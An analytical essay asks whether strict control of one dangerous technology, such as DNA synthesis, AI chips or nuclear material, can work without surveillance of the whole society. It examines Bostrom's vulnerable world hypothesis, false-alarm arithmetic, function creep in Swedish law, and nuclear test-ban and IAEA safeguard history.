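# Whether controlling one dangerous technology requires surveillance of the whole society

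## The two claims and how detection works

Domain-limited control means strict rules and monitoring for one technology or activity, with no new powers over anything else. Nuclear material is the familiar model. Inspectors account for uranium and plutonium at the plants that handle them, and leave most of the economy alone. Several writers want similar treatment for other technologies that could kill on a very large scale. For biology, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) lists background checks on staff in some kinds of laboratory, licences for amateur biohackers, and restricting DNA synthesis to a few closely monitored providers instead of letting anybody buy a machine. For artificial intelligence (AI), *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines agreements that would allow specialised AI chips to run in large numbers only inside monitored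 facilities. Such schemes are appealing because people who never touch the dangerous technology would notice little difference.

Critics make two claims against controlling a single dangerous technology. The detection claim is that cheats will not work in declared laboratories, so the authorities can find covert violations only by monitoring the whole society. The drift claim is that a government that sets up monitoring for one domain will eventually use it in others.

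Either claim can be true without the other. Suppose that only a record of every payment in the country could expose a certain crime, and that the legislature restricted access so effectively that nobody ever used the record for anything else. The detection claim would then be true of that crime, and the drift claim would be false.

The reverse happened in Sweden, where a surveillance power that did not require watching the whole society was later extended to the wider public. *Function creep, altered affordances, and safeguard rollbacks* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), by the legal scholar Markus Naarttijärvi, describes a Terrorist Act of the early 1970s that let the police, with a court order, tap the phones of foreigners whom the state believed to be members of terrorist organisations and wanted to deport, but could not lawfully send home. The Act usually affected no more than three people a year.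 Official inquiries in 1988 and 1989 rejected extending such measures to the wider public, and the first called further exceptions "out of the question". In 2007 the government extended them anyway, citing the old Act as evidence that the new one was not unprecedented.

The two claims also call for different answers. If the detection claim is true of a technology, control limited to that technology either misses cheaters or turns into the general surveillance it was supposed to avoid. If only the drift claim is true, the control can work, and the difficulty is keeping it narrow.

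### A scale of monitoring

Society-wide surveillance is the routine collection or scanning of data about most people, without suspicion of any of them. Targeted monitoring covers only named facilities, materials, suppliers, licence holders or suspects. Many real systems fall between the two, so it helps to place them on a scale.

The narrowest form of monitoring is a facility inspection, in which an inspector visits a plant and checks its stock against its books. Supplier checks reach further. A firm that sells a specialised part reports who bought it, so the monitor learns something about every customer, most of whom have done nothing wrong, but nothing about anyone who never buys the part. Proposals for finding hidden AI data centres rely mostly on methods in this narrower range. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) lists inspections of suspect sites, documents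 from the companies that equip data centres, whistleblower programmes, news reports and satellite images. Satellite images are harder to classify because they cover everyone's property, although they show buildings rather than people.

Bulk data collection comes much closer to surveillance of the whole society, but it is hard to separate from targeted collection. A 2014 US presidential directive defined bulk collection as collection without "discriminants", meaning search terms such as a name or telephone number. Under that definition, an order to gather everything that matches the word "Syria" is targeted, even though it takes in vast numbers of people of no intelligence interest. The US National Research Council's *Bulk Collection of Signals Intelligence* (2015) instead classifies collection as bulk if a significant portion of the stored data has nothing to do with current targets. The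 committee acknowledged that "significant" is vague and that no bright line separates the two kinds.

The same committee found that bulk collection, unlike targeted collection, lets investigators examine a suspect's communications from before the person came under suspicion. Investigators can learn whom a new suspect telephoned last year only if somebody stored the records at the time, and no software can remove that requirement. This is a serious argument for bulk collection, but it falls well short of the detection claim because it concerns the past of people already under suspicion, not how to find suspects in the first place.

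Constant observation of individuals is the far end of the scale. Bostrom argues that some inventions could make mass destruction so easy that little other than such observation would stop it. He illustrates the idea with a "freedom tag" that everybody would wear round the neck. Its cameras and microphones would feed software that looks for suspicious activity and alerts a human officer.

### What decides how much monitoring detection needs

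How far along this scale a monitor has to go depends on the technology. Bostrom asks how long the destructive use takes to prepare, how observable the preparations are, and whether an observer can tell them from behaviour that nobody wants to forbid. Any list of relevant factors should include the last two, along with how many people are capable of the act, whether there is a chokepoint, and how many misses the world can tolerate.

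The number of actors capable of using a dangerous technology determines how many must be monitored. An atomic bomb takes several kilograms of fissile material, which is very hard to make, and Bostrom counted nine states with nuclear weapons and no private group. If a sheet of glass, a piece of metal and a battery had been enough, any inventive science student would have been a potential bomb-maker. The number of capable actors also changes over time. At first, only specialists in one type of laboratory may be able to use a new biological technique, and closer screening of job applicants there could noticeably reduce the risk. Once the technique becomes easy, screening laboratory staff no longer covers everyone who can use it. Koopmanschap and Barten expect a similar change in AI, as better algorithms reduce the computing power that a dangerous capability requires and so make it available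 to more actors.

A signature is an observable trace of an activity, such as heat, power use, particles or purchases. The visible signature of AI computing fades quickly as the installation gets smaller. A data centre with the capacity of 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips draws about ten megawatts, and its cooling plant looks odd on a building of that size. The equivalent of 100 chips fits in a twelve-metre container with no conspicuous cooling, so better cameras would not make it easier to identify.

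Even a large signature is of limited use if lawful activity leaves the same one. Smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also draw a heavy, steady load day and night. How much this matters depends on how many such lawful sites there are. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 10,000 to 30,000 data centres worldwide that draw more than a tenth of a megawatt. If a test wrongly flagged one lawful site in a hundred, inspectors checking 30,000 data centres would be sent to about 300 lawful ones, a manageable nuisance. But a tenth of a megawatt is also an ordinary load for a mid-size commercial customer, and there are millions of those. The same test run on three million sites would produce 30,000 false alarms. Much of the pressure towards wider monitoring arises because, when the first trace does not separate unlawful sites from lawful ones, the natural next step is to gather more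 data about all of them.

A chokepoint can relieve that pressure. It is a scarce input, or a small group of suppliers, that anyone doing the controlled activity must use. One company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, and three firms make the high-bandwidth memory used with those chips. A monitor who tracks each new chip from the factory does not have to recognise a data centre from the air, although this misses chips sold before the tracking began. Glass, metal and batteries have no such chokepoint. Law can sometimes create one where the market has not, which Bostrom's suggestion about DNA synthesis is meant to do. If a few providers do all the synthesis, the monitor can watch those providers.

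How reliable detection must be also depends on how many missed violations society can tolerate. In Bostrom's example of a much worse form of global warming, dangerous emissions take years to build up, the authorities can punish polluters afterwards, and a few who escape do no great harm. But if a single release of a pathogen could kill billions, detection has to catch every attempt. The lower the tolerance, the more it matters if a technology has a small signature or many look-alikes, and a method that is good enough for tax evasion may be useless against such a pathogen. The detection claim therefore has to be argued separately for each technology.

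### Deterrable and undeterrable actors

How many violations a detection system can miss and still work depends partly on how much the potential violator fears getting caught. In a booklet from the early 1980s, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) said the main purpose of its nuclear inspections was to provide assurance that states were keeping their promises. A secondary purpose was to deter breaches through the risk of early detection and the "ignominy and sanctions" that might follow. That risk deters only a government with something to lose, but it can do so even when detection isn't certain.

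Let p be the chance of detection, G what a state gains if its programme stays hidden, and L what it loses if the programme is discovered. The state gains on average from cheating only if (1 - p) × G is greater than p × L. If p is 20 per cent, a loss just over four times the gain is enough to make the state worse off on average. Real governments do not calculate so neatly, and they may misjudge p badly, but heavy penalties still tend to make up for patchy detection.

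A larger secret programme is also easier to detect. Suppose inspectors have a 20 per cent chance each year of finding any given hidden site, and that the chances are independent. A programme with ten sites stays hidden only if the inspectors miss all ten, so the chance that they find at least one in a year is 1 - 0.8^10, or about 89 per cent. At that level, a loss of about an eighth of the gain is enough to deter. A single site that must stay hidden for ten years faces the same cumulative risk, if the chance of detection each year is independent of the others.

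The weak point in this calculation is its assumption that the chances of detection are independent across sites and years. If all ten sites use the same method of concealment and inspectors cannot see through it, a program with ten sites is hardly more likely to be caught than one with a single site. A site that went undetected in its first year because it was well hidden will probably go undetected in its second. But finding one site may lead inspectors to documents and staff that reveal the others.

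A cheat can also split one large site into ten small ones, hoping each will be harder to detect. If the chances of finding each site are independent, splitting lowers the overall risk of detection only when the yearly chance for each small site is below about 2.2 per cent, since 1 - 0.978^10 is roughly 20 per cent. The chance may well fall that far where detection relies on heat or power use. Baker and colleagues think that whistleblower programmes and records of who has held each chip could still work when developers split AI work over fairly small clusters, which is a good reason not to rely on physical signatures alone.

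Deterrence does not work against somebody indifferent to punishment, so all that matters is the chance of stopping the person beforehand. Detecting a violation a year late can still lead to sanctions on a state, but it cannot undo the release of a pathogen. Bostrom calls the small fraction of people who would destroy civilisation even if they would suffer greatly for it the "apocalyptic residual". He points out that for sufficiently destructive technologies, deterrence would fail even if every one of them were certain to be caught.

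The multiplication that favoured the inspectors now works against the police. If a hundred people independently attempt such an act and the police stop each with 99 per cent reliability, the chance that they stop all hundred is 0.99^100, about 37 per cent. This is the strongest argument for the detection claim, but it holds only if the capable people are scattered through the population. If the act requires equipment found in fifty laboratories, the authorities can watch the staff of those laboratories closely and leave everyone else alone.

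### What can drift

Drift is usually called function creep or mission creep. Bert-Jaap Koops, in *The Concept of Function Creep* (2021), defines it as an "imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable" change in what a data-processing system is properly meant to do. The system ends up doing a different kind of work, through steps that seemed too small to argue about. Koops holds that creep differs from ordinary innovation because the change goes unacknowledged. Arif Kornweitz, in *Change as a trace of dominant norms*, objects that engineers build algorithmic systems to be repurposed, so creep is normal for these systems rather than a lapse. If so, drift can happen without anyone acting in bad faith.

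Surveillance can expand through broader legal powers, more data collection, or wider use of the data. The Swedish Act of 2007 broadened legal powers by allowing preventive surveillance of people the police could not previously have monitored.

A legal category can come to cover more data without itself changing. Naarttijärvi recounts that in the 1960s, Swedish surveillance of communications metadata (the record of a call without its content) meant a list of the numbers dialled from a landline. The same category now includes the minute-by-minute location of a mobile phone. Yet legislators kept repeating, almost word for word, the old assessment that metadata is much less sensitive than content.

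The use of data can change even when no new data is collected. In one of Kornweitz's examples, an employer uses a system that controls entry to company grounds to record attendance. States also put data to new uses, usually by relaxing a safeguard. When Sweden's signals intelligence agency gained access to cables crossing the border in 2008, the government barred the police from directing the collection. In 2013 the national police and the security service gained that right, on condition that they receive no intelligence about matters under criminal investigation. In 2019 a ban on using the material within criminal investigations replaced that condition.

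Limiting one of the three does not limit the other two. The National Research Council committee, for instance, described keeping bulk data behind a software "guard" that answers only permitted queries and logs each one for auditors. Such a guard can restrict use very tightly, but the data behind it is as broad as before, and a later government could get more from it by changing only the list of permitted queries.

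## Bostrom's argument for preventive policing

The closest thing to a full argument for the detection claim starts with the imaginary atomic bomb made of glass, metal and a battery. The physicist Leo Szilard had the idea of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933. Bostrom asks what would have happened if Szilard had discovered that such a bomb would work, a scenario Bostrom calls "easy nukes".

Szilard would have tried to keep the discovery secret. But colleagues who did not know why would have had little reason to stop publishing, and each colleague who did know could leak it. Suppose he then persuaded President Roosevelt to ban nuclear physics outside government laboratories. Physics departments would close, and their former staff would wonder what was so dangerous. Some would work it out and tell their friends, and foreign scientists would discover it independently. The government could try to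 eliminate the ingredients instead, but modern economies need metal, and pieces of glass would remain scattered around the countryside for a long time. Bostrom's optimistic version ends with paid informers, police raids on homes and continuous digital monitoring, after many cities have been destroyed. In the pessimistic version, order breaks down and factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons.

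Bostrom generalises from this story to the vulnerable world hypothesis. The hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, some set of capabilities will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". He counts an event as devastation if it kills at least 15 per cent of the world's people (about 1.2 billion today) or cuts world output by more than half for over a decade.

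The default condition is roughly how the world is now. States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from breaking the law, even when more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes the act. States also have no reliable way to solve global coordination problems. People's motives vary widely enough to include those of the apocalyptic residual. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

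Easy nukes are Bostrom's example of a Type-1 vulnerability: a technology so destructive and so easy to use that, in the default condition, the residual makes devastation extremely likely. (Watching individuals matters less for his other types, which mostly concern states with an incentive to strike first or millions of people who each do a little damage.) The harder a technology is to use, the more destructive it must be to qualify. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small, bulky atomic bomb, most cities would probably survive. If the same five people could spend the year making a pathogen that kills billions, Bostrom expects civilisation would last only a few years.

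### Why weaker remedies fall short

Bostrom accepts that secrecy, control of materials and deterrence each work against some threats, but he objects that none of them works against every threat. Secrecy cannot prevent other people from making the same discovery. Control of materials fails if the ingredients are already widely available when somebody finds out what they can do. Deterrence fails against what he calls the "apocalyptic residual", the people who would cause mass destruction even if they were punished for it.

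Nuclear history shows that controlling materials can still work when secrecy fails. The physicist Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, recalls that Ted Taylor, a leading American bomb designer, once gave the writer John McPhee a guarded outline of a crude weapon. After it was published, another physicist read it and worked out the design. But plutonium remained an obstacle, because nobody knows an easy way to make it and governments control its distribution.

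Bostrom also considers halting all technological development, which he regards as unrealistic and a catastrophe in itself. He instead favours slowing dangerous lines of work relative to protective ones, and would discourage research on laser isotope separation, a technique that could make uranium enrichment cheaper and easier to hide. This would delay the danger, but delay is of limited use if no defence ever arrives.

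Bostrom also expects little from reducing the number of people who want to do such things. He suggests that halving this "apocalyptic residual" might cut Type-1 risk by only 5 or 10 per cent. Nobody knows how many destroyers a future technology would require to bring civilisation down. One might be enough, or it might take thousands, and Bostrom treats each factor of ten as about equally likely. If the residual is one person in a million, a world of 8.2 billion contains 8,200 such people. They could cause devastation if the number required is anywhere from one to 8,200, a range of about 3.9 factors of ten. Halving the residual prevents devastation only if the number required is between 4,100 and 8,200, which is 0.3 of a factor of ten. The risk therefore falls by 0.3/3.9, or about 8 per cent.

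This leaves preventive policing, Bostrom's term for the capacity to stop almost any individual or small group before they carry out a gravely illegal act. It also leaves global governance, because somebody could release the pathogen in a single state that lacked such policing. He compares a state that refused to adopt it, on grounds of personal freedom, to a failed state that shelters pirates.

### The High-tech Panopticon and its price

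What Bostrom calls the High-tech Panopticon centres on a "freedom tag" worn around the neck. He says in a note that the Orwellian name is intentional. Citizens may remove the tag only in places with adequate sensors. When the software reports something suspicious, a "freedom officer" can question the wearer through the device, ask for a better view, or send an inspector, a police unit or a drone. The system blurs intimate body parts and can withhold names and faces until an investigation needs them. Other software and other people monitor the officers.

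Bostrom says that if the cost fell to about 140 dollars per person per year, the system could cover everyone on Earth for less than 1 per cent of world product. This is true only if world product exceeds 14,000 dollars per head. In 2019, when the paper came out, it was roughly 11,400 dollars at market exchange rates, so the system would have cost about 1.2 per cent of world product. At purchasing power parity, which corrects for lower prices in poorer countries, product per head was between 17,000 and 18,000 dollars, and the system would have cost about 0.8 per cent. Market rates seem the better guide for cameras, chips and data storage, which trade internationally, while purchasing power parity seems better for officers' salaries. Covering 8.2 billion people would cost 1.15 trillion dollars, close to 1 per cent of world product at market rates in 2025.

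Bostrom's claim was slightly wrong on one measure when he made it, and right on the other. The 140 dollar figure is weaker because it is a supposition about future prices, not an estimate. It comes to 38 cents a day for the device, the connection, the analysis of 24 hours of video and all the staff. Bostrom adds that the system would probably pay for itself by nearly eliminating many crimes, but only "if the system works as advertised".

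### False alarms

Whether preventive policing could work depends heavily on how rare plotters are. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the residual. If exactly one in a million does, that is 8,200 people worldwide. Suppose all of them are plotting and the software catches every one. The number of innocent people it flags then depends on its specificity, the share of innocent people it correctly clears.

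| Specificity | Innocent people flagged | Innocent people per plotter |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 82 million | 10,000 |
| 99.9% | 8.2 million | 1,000 |
| 99.99% | 820,000 | 100 |
| 99.999% | 82,000 | 10 |

Bostrom imagines that after the ruin of a few great cities, the public would probably support imprisoning a hundred innocent people for every plotter. Screening would need a specificity of about 99.99 per cent to achieve that ratio, and would put 820,000 innocent people in prison. He also mentions a policy of detaining anyone with more than a 1 per cent chance of attempting such an attack. If the estimates were accurate, this would produce at most 99 innocent prisoners per plotter. But odd purchases and angry messages are far too weak as evidence to raise the probability that someone is a plotter from one in a million to one in a hundred. That requires evidence about 10,000 times more likely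 to come from a plotter than from an innocent person.

The table also makes the system look better than it would be, because it assumes a single test, whereas the tag watches all the time. If each day counted as a separate test with 99.9 per cent specificity, and errors were independent from day to day, the software would flag about 31 per cent of innocent people, or 2.5 billion, at least once a year. To keep false alarms to a hundred per plotter each year, it could make no more than one mistake in about 3.65 million person-days. In practice, errors would cluster on people whose ordinary work looks suspicious, such as chemists, so fewer people would be flagged, but some would be flagged every week.

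In the Panopticon's favour, an alarm leads first to a second look, which harms an innocent person much less than prison would. If officers cleared nine in ten of the innocent people whom the software flagged, a ratio of 1,000 would fall to 100. Bostrom suggests in a note that the system could send anonymised video to a hundred random citizens and pass it on to the authorities only if at least ten of them saw cause for concern. Testing everybody once at 99.9 per cent specificity would require 820 million viewings. If each viewer, judging independently, had a 5 per cent chance of mistaking innocent behaviour for a threat, about 3 per cent of the innocent cases would reach the authorities. With a 10 per cent chance, more than half would reach them.

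Software that caught 99 per cent of 8,200 plotters would miss 82, each of whom could destroy a city if nuclear weapons were easy to make. Making the software more sensitive would catch some of those 82 but also cause more false alarms.

### What follows for one known technology

Summaries of Bostrom's paper tend to omit the limits he puts on his conclusion. He asks what would give civilisation a general ability to survive inventions that nobody can yet name. He concludes that there is a pro tanto reason for more surveillance, meaning a reason that others may outweigh. He lists some of those other reasons, including that surveillance helps despots and pressures people to be conventional, but does not judge which side is stronger.

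He made the same point in April 2019, after presenting the idea at the TED conference and some months before the journal version appeared. *Mass surveillance could save us from extinction, claims Professor*, an article in Oxford's student newspaper, Cherwell, quoted him as saying that the paper "doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance". The paper's wording partly explains the headline. Its summary for policymakers states that a general capacity to handle such inventions "would need a system of ubiquitous real-time worldwide surveillance". The sentence describes what a *general* capacity would require, but it is easy to read as a recommendation.

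For a single known technology, the argument is far from enough to establish the detection claim. The case for watching everyone depends on not knowing which invention will be dangerous, who will be able to use it or what they will have to buy. With a known technology, people can investigate all three. If it requires plutonium, the argument gives no reason to put cameras in people's homes. The technology resembles easy nukes only if the method is widely known, the ingredients are ordinary and a single success would be intolerable. In that case, the detection claim is probably right about it.

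Bostrom advises starting by strengthening safeguards in the domains where trouble seems most likely. For biotechnology, he suggests tracking key materials and equipment, monitoring scientists inside laboratories, making suppliers check their customers, and improving whistleblower systems. He warns that such measures cover only some scenarios and may not last. He also describes narrower versions of his extreme measures. The state could bar people under weak suspicion from the necessary equipment instead of detaining them, and it could require surveillance tags only for a list of "individuals of heightened concern".

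Monitoring a smaller group reduces the total number of false alarms but not the number per plotter. Suppose that 50,000 people have access to the controlled equipment and that they are no more dangerous than anybody else. A test with 99.9 per cent specificity still flags 1,000 innocent people for every plotter, on average. But it flags only 50 people in total, and investigators can interview 50 people. The chance that the group contains even one plotter is about 5 per cent. This approach depends on the equipment being necessary, since a plotter who can manage without it may be outside the group and never be tested.

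### A system on standby

Bostrom doubts that a new danger would be obvious early enough for governments to wait for it before building a surveillance system. A laboratory might publish a result one week, and a blogger might explain the next week how anyone could use it to kill on a vast scale. The authorities could have days or hours to respond, while a reliable system would take many years to build. He therefore considers building the system in advance and leaving most of it unused.

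Bostrom admits that this has its own danger, and quotes the writer Julian Sanchez, who imagined compulsory cameras in every home that the police could switch on only with a warrant. Officials might obey the law for years, but the cameras would be hard to remove, and a later government could abuse them. Bostrom calls such a system "turnkey totalitarianism" because a would-be tyrant would find everything already installed. A system that stored nothing while on standby would also lack the records of a suspect's past that make bulk collection attractive, so its operators would always have an argument for collecting at least a little.

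Bostrom proposes structured transparency as a safeguard, a technical and institutional design that lets a monitor learn one permitted fact and nothing else. Several independent parties would have to agree before the system could operate. Each official would receive only the information needed for their decision, with names and other details removed where possible. He thinks there may be no fundamental barrier to a system that serves its purpose well and is also "somewhat resistant" to other uses.

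Requiring several bodies to consent protects against abuse but makes a timely response to an emergency less likely. Suppose there are five bodies, and a would-be tyrant has a 10 per cent chance of capturing each one independently. The chance of capturing all five is one in 100,000. But if each body has a 95 per cent chance of responding in time to a real attack, all five will do so only 77 per cent of the time. The protection also disappears if one government appoints the members of all five, as would probably happen in most countries. Bostrom concedes that the builders may subvert a well-meant project, that flaws may appear only after a period of normal use, and that even a perfect system may inspire copies without the safeguards.

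Bostrom still thinks the risk may be worth taking, because governments that build nothing in calm times may build something much worse in a panic. A careful early project could therefore lower the risk of tyranny. That is possible, but it assumes that a frightened government would be satisfied with the careful version, when it might just as well use it as the foundation for the worse one.

In a later interview with UnHerd (2023), Bostrom described the danger more vividly than he had in the paper. He said governments could already intercept calls and messages, but could do little with most of what they collected beyond mapping who talked to whom and assigning analysts to a few suspects. AI, he said, could assess every citizen's political opinions at once and write persuasive messages tailored to each of them, and a sufficiently powerful regime might become immune to overthrow. He added that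 such a permanent surveillance dystopia might, if bad enough, count as an existential catastrophe. On that view, the Panopticon is worth having only if it removes more risk of permanent disaster than it adds, and nobody has a good estimate of either.

### Objections to the premises

Several critics doubt that the world is as vulnerable as the thought experiment suggests. In *On the vulnerable world hypothesis*, Brewer (2022) points out that the people who want to cause a catastrophe are a mixed group. Terrorists with political aims may be open to negotiation. Cults that want to end the world are not, but there are fewer of them, so other things being equal they are less likely to be competent. Brewer adds that terrible attacks already look feasible but rarely happen, so either they are harder than they look, the people who want them are less able, or existing prevention works better than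 its critics think.

All three explanations may be partly true of today's technologies. They are less reassuring about a future technology with a Type-1 vulnerability, which is by definition easy to exploit, so an attacker would need less competence. Bostrom also notes that al-Qaeda and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo both sought nuclear and biological weapons.

Tabarrok (2022), in *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, argues that most dangerous inventions have antidotes. Better vaccines, protective equipment or stronger immune systems could deal with bioterrorism as well as surveillance could. If every danger has an antidote, faster innovation makes it more likely that the antidote arrives in time. But an antidote has to be deployed as well as discovered. An attacker needs to release a pathogen only once, in one place, while a vaccine has to reach billions of people. Showing that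 masks would stop a given pathogen also doesn't refute Bostrom, because a technology that masks can stop is not a Type-1 vulnerability. Tabarrok's point does narrow the set of technologies that qualify, which is very useful for a known technology because every cheap defence lowers the reliability that monitoring has to achieve.

Tabarrok also uses the historical record to bound the danger. If humanity has made about a billion inventions without disaster, and that record was more likely than not, then any batch of 100,000 inventions must have at least a 99.993 per cent chance of being safe. Tabarrok thinks the world might reach three billion inventions a year in about two centuries, and at that rate the same bound allows an 88 per cent chance of catastrophe in a single year. This figure is an upper limit on the risk rather than an estimate, but it shows that a clean record so far does not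 rule out a high risk later.

In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Ćirković offers two gentler alternatives as additions to Bostrom's framework. The first is to map possible technologies and how they depend on one another, so that researchers can foresee and avoid the dangerous ones. He observes that a good mechanic does not need to monitor every part of a car, because he knows which parts tend to fail. But a reliable map of catastrophic technologies could also help people who want to build them. Bostrom notes that risk assessment can itself create dangerous information, and Taylor's hint to McPhee is a small example. The most useful parts of the map would have to be secret, and secrecy was the first remedy to fail in the easy-nukes story.

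The other alternative is to shrink the apocalyptic residual by opposing totalitarianism and deradicalising its victims. Ćirković names the effect after Ye Wenjie, a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who is persecuted in China's Cultural Revolution and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. If oppression produces people like her, creeping surveillance could enlarge the group it is meant to stop.

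How much this matters depends on how good the surveillance is. If it stops 99 per cent of attempts, the residual would have to grow a hundredfold before more attempts succeeded than with no surveillance, but if it stops only half, the residual would just have to double. Mediocre surveillance is therefore most at risk from Ćirković's vicious circle. His evidence for the size of the effect is a novel and some older scholarship on totalitarian regimes. The earlier arithmetic suggests that halving the residual through deradicalisation would reduce the risk by less than a tenth. Ćirković replies that some dangerous technologies would probably need several people working together. If so, having fewer recruits would reduce the risk by more than Bostrom calculates.

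### The risk of tyranny

Tabarrok's other objection is that a world surveillance state would itself be a catastrophic risk. It could prevent disasters only while it stayed in power, so it would have a reason to crush dissent, find scapegoats and suppress any innovation that might strengthen its rivals. He also argues that a state able to solve a problem may not choose to do so. States could abolish wasteful farm subsidies, but they keep them because a small organised group benefits, and he doubts that a global state would do better.

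Bostrom's argument supports only the ability to suppress acts that nearly everyone abhors. It does not require a permanent, all-purpose surveillance state, and strict monitoring of a few activities might be temporary. Tabarrok replies that governments seldom give such powers back, which is the drift claim and cannot be settled by a thought experiment.

Brewer considers the same danger, first assuming that good people run the surveillance, that it is extremely effective, that the public has voted for it and that it covers the world. Such surveillance would still discourage eccentricity and make people less willing to try out unpopular ideas, even in private. Brewer then removes the assumptions one at a time. Removing effectiveness seems to weaken the case for surveillance most, because an unreliable system would still do most of the harm, and a public that trusted it would prepare less for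 the disasters it missed. Someone certain that devastation was coming could accept even these harms, but nobody is certain, so the objection is strongest where Bostrom's argument is most speculative.

*Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2024) criticises the study of existential risk as undemocratic because it relies on utilitarian and longtermist values that most people do not share. The criticism of values does not quite fit Bostrom's paper, since his threshold of 15 per cent of humanity dead is alarming on almost any moral view. The criticism about democracy fits better, because how much freedom to give up for protection against an unproven danger is a political choice, and a global system would impose one answer on countries that had chosen another.

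Nielsen accepts much of this and asks whether a surveillance system could leave people at least as free as they are now. He calls such a system "provably beneficial surveillance". It would detect and suppress catastrophic threats while guaranteeing existing liberties, many kinds of privacy and the freedom to pursue most science. He uses "provably" to cover mathematical proofs where they apply and very strong practical safeguards elsewhere.

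Nielsen is encouraged that large technology companies and the US National Security Agency seem to have done individuals less harm than he would have predicted in 2000, even though Apple knows far more about him than the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, knew about the typical citizen. This is weak evidence about a worldwide system. Apple can't arrest anyone, it operates under courts it doesn't control, and its customers can buy another phone. Nielsen's better argument is that few people have seriously tried to design beneficial surveillance. Most surveillance systems have had little outside oversight and no effective competition, and they rarely divide the work among parties with different motives, so there may be easy improvements. But Nielsen also thinks that surveillance tends naturally towards monopoly, which is a problem for any design that relies on competition. He says the work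 of designing provably beneficial surveillance is still to be done.

A more modest idea is to limit what the system looks for. Leong (2020), in *Is some kind of minimally-invasive mass surveillance required for catastrophic risk prevention?*, proposes monitoring everyone but only for threats above a certain scale, perhaps with technology that keeps anyone from seeing the rest. Narrow scanning of this kind exists for some illegal images. One commenter replied that governments would soon lobby to use the system against ordinary terrorism, and that people would censor themselves whatever the official guarantees. The commenter preferred something like the sales records that American gun dealers must keep, and suggested similar records for synthetic biology. They conceded that this would not work well for cyberweapons, because anyone can write one on an ordinary computer.

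Leong agreed that mass surveillance would be terrifying, but suspected that record-keeping would fail once a single person could kill tens of thousands or millions. Greater destructiveness makes each missed killer more deadly, but does not by itself make the killer harder to find. A sales record is as informative about a weapon that kills a million people as about one that kills ten, provided the killer has to buy something that few people sell and few people need.

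## Nuclear safeguards and the Additional Protocol

The first serious plan for international control of the atomic bomb relied on the fact that few people sell or need uranium. Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) drew it up for the US State Department in under two months, in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*. It is usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal report, after Dean Acheson, whose committee asked for it, and David Lilienthal, who chaired the five consultants. They observed that protection would be "vastly more difficult" if atomic energy could come from clay or iron, a possibility like the one Bostrom described some seventy years later in his easy-nukes story. But no chain reaction can start without uranium, so the plan had a specific material to control.

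The consultants first considered, then unanimously rejected, a scheme that would let each country build its own reactors and enrichment plants, forbid bombs, and send inspectors. Most of the work that leads to a power station also leads to a bomb, so inspectors would have to judge what a government intended. They would need to know each plant as well as its operators did, and they could not search intelligently for a factory that worked on a principle they had never heard of. By one estimate, a single plant that enriched uranium by gaseous diffusion (pumping it as a gas through porous barriers) would need 300 inspectors. They would question staff of every rank and check where scientists and engineers worked, "probably including students".

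That last item is a small example of the detection claim. If dangerous work is lawful and inspectors can't tell from a plant what it is for, they have to watch people. The consultants proposed changing the law so that only an international authority could own uranium mines or run reactors and enrichment plants. A later chapter of *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, which Atomic Archive reproduces, explains that inspectors would then not have to prove that a national mine served a warlike purpose, because its mere existence would be a "red light". Acheson's committee also liked the freedom the plan left to national and private research outside the dangerous steps.

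The plan would have imposed little on individuals but required governments to hand over an entire industry. Later in 1946, Bernard Baruch presented a revised version to the United Nations, with added punishments that no great power could veto, and the Soviet Union rejected it. Nobody knows whether international ownership would have worked. The consultants' pessimism about inspection is easier to test, because the world later tried roughly the arrangement they had warned against.

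### Seven inspections or three

Before that, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union tried to ban a single activity, nuclear test explosions, and began negotiating in 1958. A test in the open air scatters radioactive debris that other countries can collect. An underground test shakes the ground much as a small earthquake does, and scientists then often could not distinguish the two using seismometer records. The Americans therefore wanted the right to send teams to the sites of some suspicious tremors in the Soviet Union each year.

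Soviet leaders regarded these visits as a cover for espionage. By early 1963 the United States had cut its demand from twenty inspections a year to seven, and Nikita Khrushchev was offering three. (Khrushchev believed an American negotiator had said three or four would be enough, but the negotiator denied it.) Neither side compromised further. The treaty they signed in August 1963 bans tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each country could monitor with its own instruments, but not underground. The two superpowers eventually carried out about three times as many tests underground as in the atmosphere.

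The gap between seven inspections and three, which kept underground tests out of the treaty, looks too small to justify that outcome on the following assumptions. Suppose that Soviet territory produced 70 ambiguous tremors a year, that five of them were secret tests, and that inspectors chose tremors at random and always recognised a test site when they reached one. Seven inspections would have had about a 42 per cent chance of catching at least one test, and three about a 20 per cent chance. By the deterrence formula given earlier, even three would have been enough to deter a government that stood to lose about four times as much from exposure as it gained from the tests. Inspectors would have gone to the most suspicious tremors first, so assuming random choice understates their chances, while assuming perfect recognition overstates them.

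The Soviet objection applied the drift claim to states: inspectors sent to investigate tremors would also map military bases. This concern had some basis. In March 1999 the Washington Post reported that American intelligence had hidden eavesdropping equipment in the monitoring system of the UN Special Commission, which searched Iraq for chemical and biological weapons and missiles. American intelligence used the equipment to listen to the Iraqi military without the commission's knowledge.

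### Accounting for declared material

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept IAEA safeguards on all their nuclear material. They may still mine, enrich and reprocess. From the early 1970s the agency and these states signed comprehensive safeguards agreements, which treat nuclear material much as an auditor treats cash. The operator of a plant measures what it holds, the state reports the figures, and inspectors check them. The central quantity is the material unaccounted for:

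material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts - shipments - closing stock

The International Atomic Energy Agency uses seals on containers and cameras in storage halls to monitor nuclear material between inspections. It aims to detect the loss of a "significant quantity", which is 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, roughly the amount needed for a first bomb.

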